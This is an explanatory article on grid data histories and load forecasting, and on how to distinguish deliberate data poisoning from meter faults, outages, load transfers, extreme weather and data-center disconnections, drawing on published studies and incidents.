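# Telling deliberate poisoning from meter faults, outages and extreme weather in power grid data

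## What is a grid data history, and what does it mean to poison one?

Grid operators have to keep electricity supply and demand equal from moment to moment, so they need to know in advance roughly how much power their customers will use. They estimate this with load forecasting, which predicts demand from past demand, weather and the calendar. Load forecasting models, like many of the models that monitor the grid for trouble, are trained on a data history, the stored record of demand, weather and sensor readings over several years.

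A grid's data history always contains errors, gaps and unusual values, because meters break, communication links drop, storms black out whole districts, and a cold night occasionally pushes demand to a record high. Poisoning means changing that history on purpose so that a model trained on it goes wrong in a way that suits the attacker. It is hard to detect because a poisoned value can be identical to one caused by a fault, an outage or extreme weather. A utility that confuses them may spend weeks looking for an intruder who does not exist, or may train its models on an intruder's numbers for years.

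### From the sensor to the training set

A data history can be as small as a few files. The dataset described in *GEFCom2012 load forecasting data* (Hong, 2016), from a public forecasting competition, includes a load history, a temperature history and a holiday list. A utility holds much more. Customer meters send in each household's consumption, usually for billing. *Cyber-Resilient System Identification for Power Grid through Bayesian Integration* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes the telemetry that substations send, which contains voltages and power flows from remote terminal units, voltage and current phasors (size and phase angle together) from newer phasor measurement units, and the open or closed status of lines and breakers. Temperatures come from weather services outside the utility.

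No meter measures the demand of a whole area. In the United States the job of balancing an area falls to a balancing authority, an organization that keeps supply and demand equal there, and it works out demand by subtraction:

$$D = NG - TI$$

Here $NG$ is net generation inside the area and $TI$ is total interchange, the net flow out over the tie lines to neighboring areas. An area that generates 13,000 megawatts (MW) and exports 3,000 MW has a demand of 10,000 MW. A fault in any generator or tie-line meter therefore causes an error in the demand figure, even if the customers' meters are working correctly.

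According to a user guide from the US Energy Information Administration, or EIA (2016), the number then passes through automated steps from the meters to energy management and accounting systems and on to publication, and any of these steps can break. EIA (2022) requires each authority to file its demand within 60 minutes of the end of the hour. According to the 2016 guide, authorities file again at 7 a.m. the next day, and this filing may include overnight revisions. They also file interchange twice, because neighboring authorities have until the end of the next business day to agree on what flowed between them. Two people who copy the same hour on different days can therefore get different values without anyone having tampered with the data.

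The next steps are screening, which uses rules to flag suspicious values, and imputation, which replaces missing or flagged values with estimates. *Developing reliable hourly electricity demand data through screening and imputation* (Ruggles, Farnham and colleagues, 2020) describes EIA's rules. EIA flagged an hour only if the value was missing, negative, zero, or at least 1.5 times the highest demand the authority had ever reported. It then substituted the authority's own day-ahead forecast, if that forecast was trustworthy. Otherwise it used the previous hour's value, then the value from the same hour of the previous day, and finally zero. EIA made these substitutions only in regional and national totals and left each authority's own series as reported. A model trained on regional totals is therefore trained, for some hours, on forecasts instead of measured demand.

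Ruggles and colleagues filled the gaps more carefully, estimating each missing value from the demand of all other authorities in that hour, the hours just before and after, and the usual level for the season and time of day. When they tested the method on good values they had hidden, the estimates were off by 3.5% on average.

Users can now choose among versions of the data, so a forecaster who downloads the wrong column changes the training data without editing any values. Catalyst Cooperative, a group that cleans and republishes US energy data, provides one column of demand as reported and another with the odd values replaced. Its *EIA Form 930* documentation calls the replacements "plausible (if not exactly correct)". Catalyst Cooperative's *Timeseries Imputation* credits the rules for flagging odd values to Ruggles and others. Its *core eia930 hourly operations* lists three versions of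 net generation: the original report, one that EIA adjusted for commercial transfers, and one in which EIA removed outliers and filled gaps.

### How a forecasting model learns from the record

The biggest drivers of US demand are temperature, time of day and day of the week, according to EIA (2020). The standard regression in the field, which forecasters call the vanilla model, uses these plus the month and a slow trend. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) includes three variants of it among ten benchmarks because it is so prevalent. Song, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *HOPS*, give it in a form equivalent to

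$$y_t = f(T_t) + k_0 + k_1 t + k_2 M_t + k_3 W_t + k_4 H_t + k_5 H_t W_t$$

in which $y_t$ stands for demand in hour $t$ and $k_1 t$ is the slow trend. $H_t$, $W_t$ and $M_t$ are sets of on-off switches for the 24 hours of the day, the seven weekdays and the twelve months. The product $H_t W_t$ gives 8 a.m. on Monday a different level from 8 a.m. on Sunday. The function $f$ contains temperature, its square and its cube, each also multiplied by the hour switches and the month switches. The powers let the curve bend, since people use more power when it is cold and again when it is hot, and the products let the same temperature mean different things at 3 a.m. and at 6 p.m.

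After forecasters drop the terms that duplicate others, 289 variables remain: one for trend, 168 for the pairs of hour and weekday, 12 for months, 72 for temperature by hour and 36 for temperature by month. Training means choosing the coefficients that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible, a residual being the recorded value minus the value the model predicts for it. Song and colleagues trained on hourly New England data from 2012 to 2014 and tested on 2015. They scored the forecasts by MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error:

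$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left|\frac{y_t-\hat y_t}{y_t}\right| \times 100\%$$

The vanilla model's MAPE was 3.54% for New England as a whole and 4.64% in its worst zone, southeastern Massachusetts.

Because the fit squares the residuals, an hour that is 30% off counts about 56 times as much as one that is 4% off. Even so, a single false hour in three years of data usually has little effect. Each combination of hour and weekday occurs about 157 times in that period, so one value that is 30% too high raises the average for that combination by only about 0.2%. The effect is larger at the cold end of the temperature curve, where a history might hold just ten hours at a given temperature and one such value would raise their average by 3%. False values therefore have to be numerous or fall where true ones are scarce to do damage, whether they come from a person or a broken meter.

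### Poisoning, live attacks and false data injection

In its current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks partly by when they happen. Poisoning attacks happen during training. In data poisoning, the kind relevant to a data history, an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The aim may be to ruin the model in general, which NIST calls an availability attack, or to change its output in a few chosen cases, which NIST calls targeted poisoning. On a grid, an availability attack could make a forecast poor all year, while targeted poisoning could make it fail only on cold evenings.

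Attacks on a model's live inputs leave the training alone. NIST calls them evasion attacks. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, designed one in which the attacker knows none of the forecasting model's parameters and can only nudge the temperatures going into it, within limits meant to avoid detection. Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, put both kinds of attack in one expression, in which the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the model's loss as large as possible:

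$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

A live attack leaves the coefficients $\theta$ correct, so the forecast recovers as soon as true temperatures return. Poisoning puts $\delta$ into the training data, which makes $\theta$ itself wrong. The model then gives bad forecasts from good inputs until somebody retrains it on a clean history. Agah and colleagues found much less research on poisoning than on evasion in power grids, which they attribute to an assumption that training is secure.

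False data injection is an older idea from grid engineering. Control rooms estimate the state of the network, mainly the voltage at each point, from a snapshot of measurements $z$. Physics relates the measurements to the voltages $v$ by $z = h(v) + \text{noise}$. A random meter error usually breaks this relationship, which makes it detectable. In the attack that Li and colleagues describe, the intruder picks a false state $v'$ and sends the matching measurements, $z' = h(v') + \text{noise}$. These measurements are consistent with each other, so the operators accept the false state.

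False data injection is usually meant to mislead people or software while the grid is running. But control systems archive their measurements, and the injection becomes poisoning when the utility trains a model on the false values. Agah and colleagues note this overlap and observe that "data poisoning" is the term more specific to machine learning.

### Is the value true, and did someone intend it?

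NIST's taxonomy assumes an attacker and excludes flaws that arise without one, such as plain inaccuracy. A utility looking at a strange number cannot make that assumption. It has to ask both whether the value matches what happened on the grid and whether anyone meant it to be there, and answering one question does not answer the other.

| | Nobody intended it | Somebody intended it |
|---|---|---|
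| **The value is true** | Genuine extreme: rare weather or rare demand, correctly recorded | Real demand that someone created on purpose |
| **The value is false** | Recording error: a broken meter, a lost message, a clock fault | Deliberate false value, including poisoning |

The top right corner includes MadIoT, an attack mentioned by Li and colleagues that manipulates demand itself by switching large numbers of hijacked household appliances. The meters would record the surge accurately. The bottom right corner includes more than poisoning, because a customer who tampers with a meter to cut the electricity bill also deliberately puts false values into the record, with no interest in anyone's forecast.

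Whether a reading is true depends on what it is meant to measure. After a storm has cut the lines, a low reading correctly measures the power delivered but understates what customers wanted, a gap known as suppressed demand. EIA's guide describes a similar problem in accounting, where some authorities counted customers outside their tie lines under commercial contracts, so the same term covered different quantities in different places.

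For some purposes, it is enough to know which values to distrust. Yue, Hong and Wang (2019), in *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting*, set out to detect anomalies so that forecasts would stay accurate on contaminated data, which doesn't require knowing the cause. Intent matters when the utility decides what to do next. A technician can fix a broken meter, but an intruder with access to the archive may come back and may already have changed other values that look ordinary.

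### One winter hour, four stories

Suppose an area's demand is usually about 10,000 MW at 6 p.m. on a January weekday. The history shows 13,000 MW for one such hour, 30% more than usual.

It may have been extremely cold, with electric heaters running everywhere at once. In that case, the meters worked, customers did use 13,000 MW, and a forecaster would want to keep this hour more than any other.

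Or the area may have been generating 13,000 MW and exporting 3,000, as on any other evening, when the interchange feed failed and the system stored a zero. Subtracting interchange from generation then gives $13{,}000 - 0 = 13{,}000$. Such errors do happen. According to EIA's guide, the Douglas County utility district, a small authority in Washington State, reported zero total interchange for one hour on November 25, 2015 and for another on Christmas Day.

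In the third story, an intruder has broken into the archive and raised the recorded demand for several cold January evenings by 30%, so the next model trained on those records will forecast too much demand whenever it is cold. An intruder who wanted to hide the tampering could instead block the interchange feed and let the subtraction produce the same figure of 13,000.

Hijacked appliances could do it too, in principle. Adding 3,000 MW would take 1.5 million two-kilowatt heaters, so this is the least likely explanation for an area of this size. But 750 heaters would be enough on a neighborhood line that normally carries 5 MW.

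EIA's screening rule would pass the value in all four cases, because it flags values at least 1.5 times the past maximum and this one is only 1.3 times the usual level. A forecasting model with typical errors near 4% would detect it, since a residual near 30% stands out. The utility would then have found an anomaly, a value that departs from what a model or rule predicts or allows. Deciding what caused the anomaly, called attribution, is a separate task, and the figure of 13,000 doesn't help with it.

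### What a wrong forecast costs

The harm depends on the direction of the error. Agah and colleagues note that when a forecast is too high, operators may start generators they do not need or draw down storage, which wastes energy and money. When it is too low, they may not have enough power ready and may have to cut off some customers to save the rest of the system, which is called load shedding. Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, also expected such attacks to hurt power companies' finances and the resilience of grids.

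Accidental errors can be just as expensive, particularly in long-range planning, where a few peak hours determine how much capacity to build. *Usable electricity usage data for the United States*, by the team behind the Ruggles data, gives an example. If four extreme hourly values had been left in one demand series, the team's model would have designed a system able to deliver 60,000 MW, when the reasonable-looking data called for about 40,000 MW. The team removed the four values as errors. If they had come from a real cold snap, removing them would have left the planned system about 20,000 MW short.

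## What do faults, outages and extreme weather leave in the record?

Most natural anomalies, the odd values that nobody intended, have a physical cause that leaves a recognizable shape: a flat line, a spike, a gap, a sudden step, or a hump several days long. How long an anomaly lasts and how widely it spreads are also clues. A broken meter corrupts one series until somebody fixes it, while a cold front raises demand across a whole region for days.

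### How common the trouble is

Ruggles and colleagues counted the gaps and odd values in the first four years of US hourly demand data, from July 2015 to July 2019. A complete record for their 54 balancing authorities would have held 1,893,456 hourly values. Of these, 41,015 (2.2%) were missing, and the team's eight screening rules flagged another 9,016 (0.5%). On average, each authority had about 190 missing hours and 42 flagged hours per year.

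| What the rule looks for | Hours flagged |
|---|---|
| The same value repeated, from the third hour on | 3,861 |
| Leftover values inside a chaotic stretch | 1,773 |
| A spike lasting a single hour | 1,212 |
| Negative or zero demand | 863 |
| A value far from the usual level for that time of day | 671 |
| An hour next to an enormous value | 285 |
| A run of hours that breaks away from its surroundings | 181 |
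| An enormous value, at least ten times the authority's median | 170 |

The number of replacement values varied widely between authorities. New York's grid operator needed only 28 in the four years, while one small authority with a median demand of 90 MW needed 4,778, or nearly 14% of its hours. Two authorities had such bad data that the team left them out of the 54. One was OVEC, a small authority in the Ohio Valley that has since merged into a larger neighbor. A third of its hours were missing, and more than 16% of the values it reported were identical to the hour before, sometimes for hundreds of hours in a row. The other, SEC, reported negative or zero demand in 13% of its hours.

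Some of the flagged values were probably correct. Authorities report demand in whole megawatts, so a small one can easily report the same value for three hours in a row around its daily peak or low. When Ruggles and colleagues reran their rules on the cleaned data, the rule for repeated values still flagged 608 hours, mostly at authorities averaging under 300 MW. The team sorted hours by shape without establishing what had happened in each, so the counts cannot be used to determine how many came from broken equipment or to rule out tampering.

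An updated release of the dataset, *EIA_Cleaned_Hourly_Electricity_Demand_Data*, extends the cleaned series to the end of 2024 and adds subregions of the larger authorities. Catalyst Cooperative still applies the 2020 rules, both to this data and to a similar federal collection that goes back to 2006. To test its replacement method, it copies the pattern of gaps from months in which it had to replace between 10% and 50% of one organization's values. Its table *out_eia930__hourly_operations*, which runs into 2026, includes a code for why each value was replaced. These codes come from the Ruggles rules, so they can show that a value was part of a flat run, but not what caused the flat run.

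### Sensors that stick, drift or spike

A sensor sticks when a part jams, or when the software reading it keeps returning the last good value. The record then shows a flat line where demand should rise and fall every day. *Data Cleaning in the Energy Domain* (Akouemo Kengmo Kenfack, 2015) surveys the causes of bad data at gas and electric utilities and gives the example of a gas utility whose reported consumption did not change from April 10 to May 24, 2011. A flat line can also appear without any meter fault, when a utility has only a total for a period and divides it evenly among the days.

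Drift is harder to see. As electronic parts age and calibration slips, readings slowly move away from the true values. If a meter's readings rise by 0.5% a month, they are about 6% too high after a year, yet no hour looks out of place beside its neighbors. The Ruggles rule for unusual levels would miss this because it compares each hour with the median of the surrounding 48 hours, which have drifted as well. A regression with a trend term, such as the vanilla model, would treat the drift as growth in demand. The error may become visible only when a technician recalibrates the meter and the series drops by about 6% overnight, which makes the correct readings look anomalous.

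Spikes come from electrical interference, a corrupted message or a reading that the system counts twice. They usually last one reading and affect one meter, plus any demand total calculated from it.

### Wrong units, clocks and labels

In many cases the sensor works and the mistake happens afterward. Akouemo Kengmo Kenfack lists data in mismatched units, such as a series that is partly in watts and partly in kilowatts, which makes the values differ by a factor of 1,000. Mistakes with the meter factor, the multiplier that turns a meter's raw count into energy, are less obvious. If a technician installs equipment with a different factor and nobody updates the software, every later reading is wrong by the same ratio. The readings keep their daily and weekly pattern but jump to a higher or lower level until somebody corrects the factor.

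The sign of a reading can also be wrong. Akouemo Kengmo Kenfack treats negative consumption as an error, typically caused by a misconfigured system that has merged the wrong data. That is reasonable for a household's consumption or a whole authority's demand, but a substation's load can really be negative when the solar panels and wind turbines behind it produce more than its customers use. Bouman, Schmeitz and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Better Load Estimates by Combining Anomaly and Change Point Detection*, studied 180 substation series from the Dutch grid company Alliander and found negative loads recorded as positive, because some substations measure only the size of the current and not its direction. On a sunny day, the record from such a substation shows a midday hump of demand where there was a surplus.

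Clock errors move correct values to the wrong hour. If demand climbs from 8,000 MW at 6 a.m. to 9,000 MW at 7 a.m. and the clock runs an hour slow, the record shows 9,000 MW at 6 a.m., which is 12.5% too high. In the evening, as demand falls, the same fault makes the readings too low. The day's total and peak hardly change, so a rule that checks only for extreme values misses the error. Daylight saving time creates a smaller version of the problem twice a year, because local time skips an hour in spring and repeats one in autumn. Catalyst Cooperative keeps only universal time for this reason and because some authorities report in a time zone that does not match their location.

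Accurate readings can be labelled with the wrong place. Bouman and colleagues compared each Dutch substation's readings with an estimate built up from its customers' consumption. They found that most failures of the estimate came from incorrect network maps, which included customers the substation didn't serve or left out some it did. *Delivery Point Load Forecasting* (Sobhani, 2020), a dissertation based on 428 substation meters at one US utility, contains a possible example. In its summary of one zone, two meters have the same standard deviation and the same maximum over eleven years, and their averages differ by one kilowatt-hour in 11,488. The utility may have stored one meter's readings under two names, or the summary may contain an error.

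Category definitions change as well. In the second half of 2024, EIA replaced its categories for wind, solar and hydro power with finer ones. According to Catalyst Cooperative, comparing solar output in 2023 and 2025 requires adding several columns together. A program that reads only the old solar column would wrongly show solar output stopping abruptly when the categories changed.

### Lost messages and late data

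When a communication link fails, the meter usually goes on measuring but its readings do not arrive. Depending on the software, the archive may store a blank, a zero or the last value it received. Bouman and colleagues found that communication errors in the Dutch data typically appeared as repeated values, and treated a run of five identical quarter-hour readings as missing data. A lost link can therefore look just like a stuck sensor. If many meters share the link, their readings all go flat or blank at the same moment.

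Another anomaly can appear when the link returns. Some meters store their readings and send them later, so true values eventually fill the gap. Other systems recover only the running total. Suppose a neighborhood line delivers 5 megawatt-hours (MWh) every hour and the link fails for six hours. The archive may show six zeros followed by 35 MWh, which is the missing 30 plus 5 for the current hour. The total is right, but all seven hourly values are wrong. Dividing the 35 MWh evenly among the seven hours would remove the spike, but it would also erase any real rise or fall in demand during the gap.

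Ruggles and colleagues counted two kinds of hours in EIA's database as missing, those with an empty value and those for which a query returned nothing. To test the effect of careless cleaning, they also prepared a version of the data with zeros in place of missing and negative values. A model trained on that version would learn from hours in which an entire region appeared to use no electricity.

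### Outages and the surge that follows

An outage leaves a low or zero reading that may be correct. Sobhani mentions falling trees, lightning, failed equipment and squirrels touching the wires as causes, and describes most such outages as short and limited to one or a few neighborhoods. These outages are easy to see in a substation's data, where a large share of the load may disappear, but are often invisible in the total for a city or state. A hurricane or ice storm can cut power to many substations at once and keep some off for days.

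Whether an outage appears as a zero or a gap often depends on how the equipment is powered. A household meter that runs on the line it measures stops reporting when the line fails, which leaves a gap, while a substation monitor with a battery can keep running and correctly record zeros. If the software replaces gaps with zeros, a neighborhood without power looks the same in the archive as one with a broken meter.

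One of Sobhani's meters had a long gap in its readings in April 2014. Sobhani had searched for load moving between meters and found none for this one, so he concluded that a power outage could explain the gap. A failed meter would explain it just as well, so the cause remains uncertain. The cause made little difference to forecasting, since removing the 299 hours with the largest residuals, whatever had produced them, cut the forecast error from 9.5% to 7.1%.

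When power returns, demand can rise well above its normal level, which engineers call cold load pickup. Heaters normally switch on and off independently, so if each of 1,000 heaters runs 40% of the time, about 400 are on at any moment. After several hours without power in winter, every house is cold and all 1,000 start together, making the heating load two and a half times its usual level. The load falls over the next few hours as houses warm up and thermostats switch the heaters off at different times. The record shows a drop and then a peak that the outdoor temperature cannot explain, but both are real changes in demand.

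### Load that moves between substations

Grid companies can often feed the same customers from more than one substation. When a cable fails or a substation needs maintenance, operators switch some customers to a neighboring substation, which Sobhani calls a load transfer. The customers may not notice, but the reading on one substation's meter suddenly drops and the reading on another's rises by about the same amount.

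Sobhani found 177 load transfers in up to eleven years of readings from the 428 meters. Three quarters were temporary, and most of those lasted less than a month. In 63% of cases the entire load moved, so the first meter read zero, as it would in an outage. The partial transfers moved more than 80% of the load on average. Many transfers began in March, April or October, when demand is moderate and utilities can take equipment out of service before the summer and winter peaks.

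Ideally, a utility would identify transfers from its log. But engineers usually keep these logs by hand, and Sobhani found that the logs omitted some transfers and listed others that did not appear in the meter data. He counted transfers by visual inspection, which he acknowledges could miss small ones or mistake other changes for transfers.

Adding together the readings from the affected meters cancels out a load transfer, because the load that leaves one meter appears on another. For one group of three meters, Sobhani's forecast error fell from 20.1% to 9.4% when he added the series together before training the model. Doing so made no difference for a pair of meters that had similar transfers in both training years.

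Duration roughly separates transfers from measurement errors. In the Dutch data, Bouman and colleagues found that anomalies of up to six hours were generally measurement errors. Those lasting between six hours and three days were a mix of longer measurement errors and short transfers. Anomalies of three to 42 days were mostly rerouted power, and those beyond 42 days came from complex rerouting, long maintenance or grid expansion. Short events were far more frequent, but long ones accounted for most of the abnormal readings. These boundaries are approximate, and they caution that other grids may need different ones.

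### Load shedding and the Texas storm of 2021

Load shedding appears as a sudden drop in load across many substations, often in similar-sized blocks, and load then stays low for hours or days. The readings are correct, but they don't include the power that disconnected customers would have used.

During Winter Storm Uri, demand on the grid that ERCOT runs for most of Texas reached a winter record of about 69,000 MW on the evening of February 14, 2021. As the cold deepened, power plants and gas supplies failed, and shortly after 1 a.m. the next day ERCOT began ordering utilities to cut customers off. This load shedding reached 20,000 MW and continued for almost three days. ERCOT later estimated that demand would have peaked at about 77,000 MW without it.

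The Texas data history therefore shows less demand in the coldest hours than on the milder evening before. A regression fitted to those readings would predict that people use less electricity in extreme cold, and because such hours are rare, little other data would correct it. Akouemo Kengmo Kenfack argues that a reading of energy delivered during an outage may be accurate but still anomalous, because a forecasting model needs data on what customers demanded, not what they received. By that standard a forecaster should replace the Uri readings, but no meter recorded what customers would have used. ERCOT's figure of 77,000 MW is also an estimate, and depends on assumptions about how people heat their homes in weather that Texas rarely has.

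### Record cold and heat

Extreme weather can also leave values that need no correction. In a cold spell, heaters run longer and many heat pumps switch on their backup electric heating, so demand can climb faster than it does in ordinary winter weather. In a heat wave, buildings stay warm overnight, so air conditioners have more heat to remove the next day. Demand usually stays high for several days, still follows its daily pattern, and rises in neighboring areas at about the same time, a combination that a broken meter rarely produces.

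A fast-moving front leaves a sharper shape in the data, and a few of the hours that Ruggles and colleagues flagged turned out to be ordinary peaks and troughs during rapid changes in the weather. Severe storms are more confusing because they cause several problems at once. In one night, an ice storm can push demand to a record high, cut lines, knock out communication links and freeze a weather station's instruments. The data may then contain genuine extremes, true zeros, false zeros and gaps within a few hours of each other.

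### Faulty weather data

A false temperature can make a correct demand reading look wrong. If a weather station reports 20°F on a 50°F evening, a forecasting model predicts heavy demand for heating, and the recorded demand falls far short of the prediction. One faulty station can cause such a gap in every area whose forecast uses it.

Purchased weather data also contains errors. The utility in Sobhani's study bought temperatures from two vendors, one covering 20 stations and the other 28, with 14 in common. When Sobhani compared the vendors' data for the same stations and times, many of the series were identical, but a considerable number were completely different. The first vendor's data included a reading of −89°F, which is lower than any temperature recorded in the United States. The second vendor's data had no such wild values, which suggested to Sobhani that the vendor filters its data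 before selling it. Filtering makes a series look more plausible, but it can't guarantee that the remaining values are right. Comparing temperatures with the demand they should have produced can expose some of the errors.

### Data centers that leave the grid together

A sudden drop in demand from data centers is a newer kind of anomaly that looks very much like tampering. On the evening of July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared from the grid in Virginia, although no utility equipment had disconnected any of it. *Incident Review*, published in January 2025 by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, traced the loss to data centers.

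A lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line, and automatic switches tried to put the line back into service three times from each end, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centers protect their computers from such dips by switching to batteries or to generators kept ready by a spinning flywheel. Many battery systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, while flywheel systems usually wait for a person to switch them back. Some data centers also count the dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, stay on backup power until somebody reconnects them. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours.

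When data centers switched from the grid to backup power one summer evening, the demand record showed a sudden drop with no widespread blackout to explain it. An intruder could leave the same drop by deleting a block of demand from the archive, but here the meters were right. The data centers' computers kept running, so a utility that asked the owners whether they had lost service could well have heard that nothing was wrong.

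PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes most of Virginia, has since reported another loss of about 1,500 MW, in February 2025, and one of about 3,800 MW on July 22, 2026, its largest yet. In the 2026 event, the voltage rose when one group of data centers disconnected, and the high voltage caused a second group to disconnect. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by a data center engineer, cites NERC's count of two losses above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many more above 100 MW. NERC's *Incident Review* (2026) describes similar behavior at cryptocurrency mines. Data from before 2024 include few disconnections on this scale, so a model trained on that data is likely to treat the next one as an error.

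How unusual the event looks depends on where and how often the utility measures. In July 2026, PJM's total load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, a drop of 3.8%, about the size of an ordinary forecast error. At a substation serving mainly data centers, almost the entire load could disappear. Hourly averages make the drop look smaller. The July loss began at 7:56 a.m., so even 3,800 MW missing for the last four minutes of the hour would lower that hour's average by only about 250 MW.

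### Causes and shapes

The table lists the usual pattern and typical duration for each cause. In the table, a value is "true" if it matches what the grid delivered, even if customers wanted more.

| Cause | Shape in the record | Usual duration | Series affected | Is the value true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck sensor | Flat line | Hours to weeks | One | No |
| Drifting sensor | Slow creep, then a step after repair | Months or years | One | No |
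| Sensor spike | Isolated jump | One reading | One, plus any total that uses it | No |
| Wrong unit or meter factor | Step by a constant ratio | Until corrected | One, or all that share the setting | No |
| Clock error | Normal curve at the wrong hour | One hour to months | One, or all on the same clock | Right value, wrong time |
| Wrong label | Plausible curve in the wrong place | Until corrected | Often two | Right value, wrong place |
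| Lost messages | Blanks, zeros or repeats, sometimes then a spike | Minutes to days | All on the same link | No, unless true readings arrive later |
| Outage | Drop to a low value, zero or blank | Minutes to days | One to many substations | Yes, if the meter still reports |
| Return of power | Peak just after an outage | Minutes to hours | The restored areas | Yes |
| Load transfer | One series steps down, another steps up | Minutes to months, or permanent | Usually two | Yes |
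| Load shedding | Sudden drop, then a low level | Hours to days | Many | Yes, but demand is suppressed |
| Record cold or heat | Broad rise with the daily rhythm intact | Days | Whole region | Yes |
| Faulty weather station | Odd temperatures, and large residuals in demand | One reading to months | Every forecast using the station | Demand yes, temperature no |
| Data centers switching to backup power | Sudden step down, with a quick or delayed return | Seconds to hours | Many large customers in one area | Yes |

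## What does poisoned data look like, and where does it resemble natural trouble?

Nearly all public knowledge about poisoned grid data comes from simulations. Researchers take a real demand history, alter some of its values, train a forecasting model on the altered copy and test it on a later, unaltered year. Some alterations are crude, such as multiplying the demand in random hours by random factors. Others are small edits that an algorithm picks for the damage they do. Most alterations resemble some natural anomaly, though less closely when an attack covers a large share of the history.

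### Random multipliers and the 2018 benchmark

Luo and colleagues ran the first systematic test in their 2018 benchmark. They took the load history from the GEFCom2012 competition, picked hours at random, and multiplied the load in each by a factor drawn from a normal or uniform distribution. They then forecast demand one year ahead, giving the models that year's actual temperatures so that weather forecast errors could not obscure the damage from the attack.

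The benchmark compared four types of model. Multiple linear regression is the family that includes the vanilla model. Support vector regression ignores small residuals and counts larger ones in proportion to their size. An artificial neural network learns its own curves from the data, and fuzzy interaction regression uses ranges instead of single numbers as coefficients. Support vector regression degraded least, followed closely by linear regression, and fuzzy interaction regression degraded most. None of the four gave satisfactory forecasts when the attacks became large.

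*A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting* (2022), a later paper from the same group, shows roughly how large that is. Luo, Hong and colleagues trained models on data from 2005 and 2006 and tested them on 2007, repeating each test ten times with different random hours. In the tests below, the load in the altered hours rose by 50% on average, but the factors varied so widely that it fell in about one altered hour in six.

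| Share of hours altered | Average rise over the whole history | MAPE, linear regression | MAPE, support vector regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| 40% | 20% | 17.4% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 25% | 22.7% | 8.9% |
| 60% | 30% | 27.4% | 12.9% |
| 70% | 35% | 32.5% | 19.8% |
| 80% | 40% | 37.2% | 28.7% |
| 90% | 45% | 42.0% | 37.3% |

If an error above 10% counts as failure, linear regression had already failed when 40% of the hours were altered, and support vector regression failed between 50% and 60%. That gap is much wider than the close second place in the 2018 ranking suggests. Even the 2022 paper's new model, which gives suspicious hours less weight, had an error of 32% when the attack covered 90% of the hours.

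Least-squares linear regression fits averages, so if 40% of the hours rise by 50%, the average rises by 20% and the model forecasts about 20% too much. Its errors in the table are slightly smaller, which would happen if the clean model's forecasts for 2007 were about 2% too low.

The direction of the changes matters more than their number. When the group altered 70% of the hours by anything from −90% to +90%, linear regression's error was only 6.9%, because the rises and falls largely cancelled out. When the changes ranged from zero to +180%, the error was 60%. Most later simulations therefore shift demand in only one direction, either up to cause waste or down to cause shortages.

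### Ramps, pulses and swapped zones

Researchers often call these standard alterations attack templates. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting research, lists ramping, scaling, random, pulse and smooth-curve templates. It also notes that an attacker can alter a related input, such as temperature, instead of the demand series.

*Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method* (Jiao, Tang and colleagues, 2019) applies random and ramping attacks to the GEFCom2012 data. In the ramping attack, recorded demand climbs steadily above the true level until the middle of a chosen period, then returns to it. Demand never changes sharply from one hour to the next, whereas a random attack can double the recorded demand for a single hour and leave the hours on either side normal. Jiao and colleagues expected extreme outliers to be easy to find and more careful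 alterations to escape detection.

Researchers have also exchanged data between zones, which they called a civil attack. They swapped part of the histories of zones 4 and 9 in the GEFCom2012 data, two industrial areas of very different size. In zone 4, linear regression had an error of 18% with 10% of the data swapped and 33% with 40% swapped. In zone 9 the error rose from 206% to 390%, but it is hard to judge the attack from those figures because Luo and colleagues had an error of 139% there with clean data. Factories had changed their consumption so much from year to year that even the unaltered history was a poor guide.

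Every value in a swapped history is a real meter reading. If the two zones were similar in size, a rule that looks for impossible numbers or broken daily patterns would accept most of these values.

### Changes chosen to pass an outlier check

A random attack is inefficient because many of its changes barely affect the model or stand out enough for a screening rule to remove them. Liang, He and Chen (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, instead treated the choice of changes as an optimization problem. They derived a formula that estimates how a round of poisoning would change a linear regression without retraining it, so they could compare many possible alterations quickly. They then used the result to attack other models, including neural networks.

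Agah and colleagues report that their attack corrupted forecasts on the GEFCom2012 data even though an outlier detector was screening the historical data. They found that it worked whether it altered the load data, the temperature data or both. Simple screening is therefore unreliable against this attack, because it assumes that harmful data will look unusual.

Wind forecasting has the same weakness. Zhang, Lin and Wang (2020), in *Robustness of Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting against False Data Injection Attacks*, showed that an attacker with limited resources could insert false data into a wind history without triggering one common detection method. They tested six forecasting models, and none stayed accurate under very strong attacks. Other detectors might still catch the false data, and neither paper shows that an attack would survive a check against outside records.

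More recent work applies the idea to models that decide how to run the grid. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025) describes attacks on fast models that take demand as input and choose each generator's output. The attacker keeps each change to the demand data within a bound to avoid attention. How tight that bound must be depends on how closely anyone inspects the data. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026), researchers altered the live inputs of a trained electricity price model and judged that a person could easily see the changes once the attack rate exceeded 0.1. Larger changes might go unnoticed in a training archive, which holds years of data that nobody may ever plot.

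### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the old attack templates. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) raises or lowers the load in up to 80% of the hours in a New England history, and *Cyber resilient machine learning framework* (2025) simulates scaling, ramping and random attacks.

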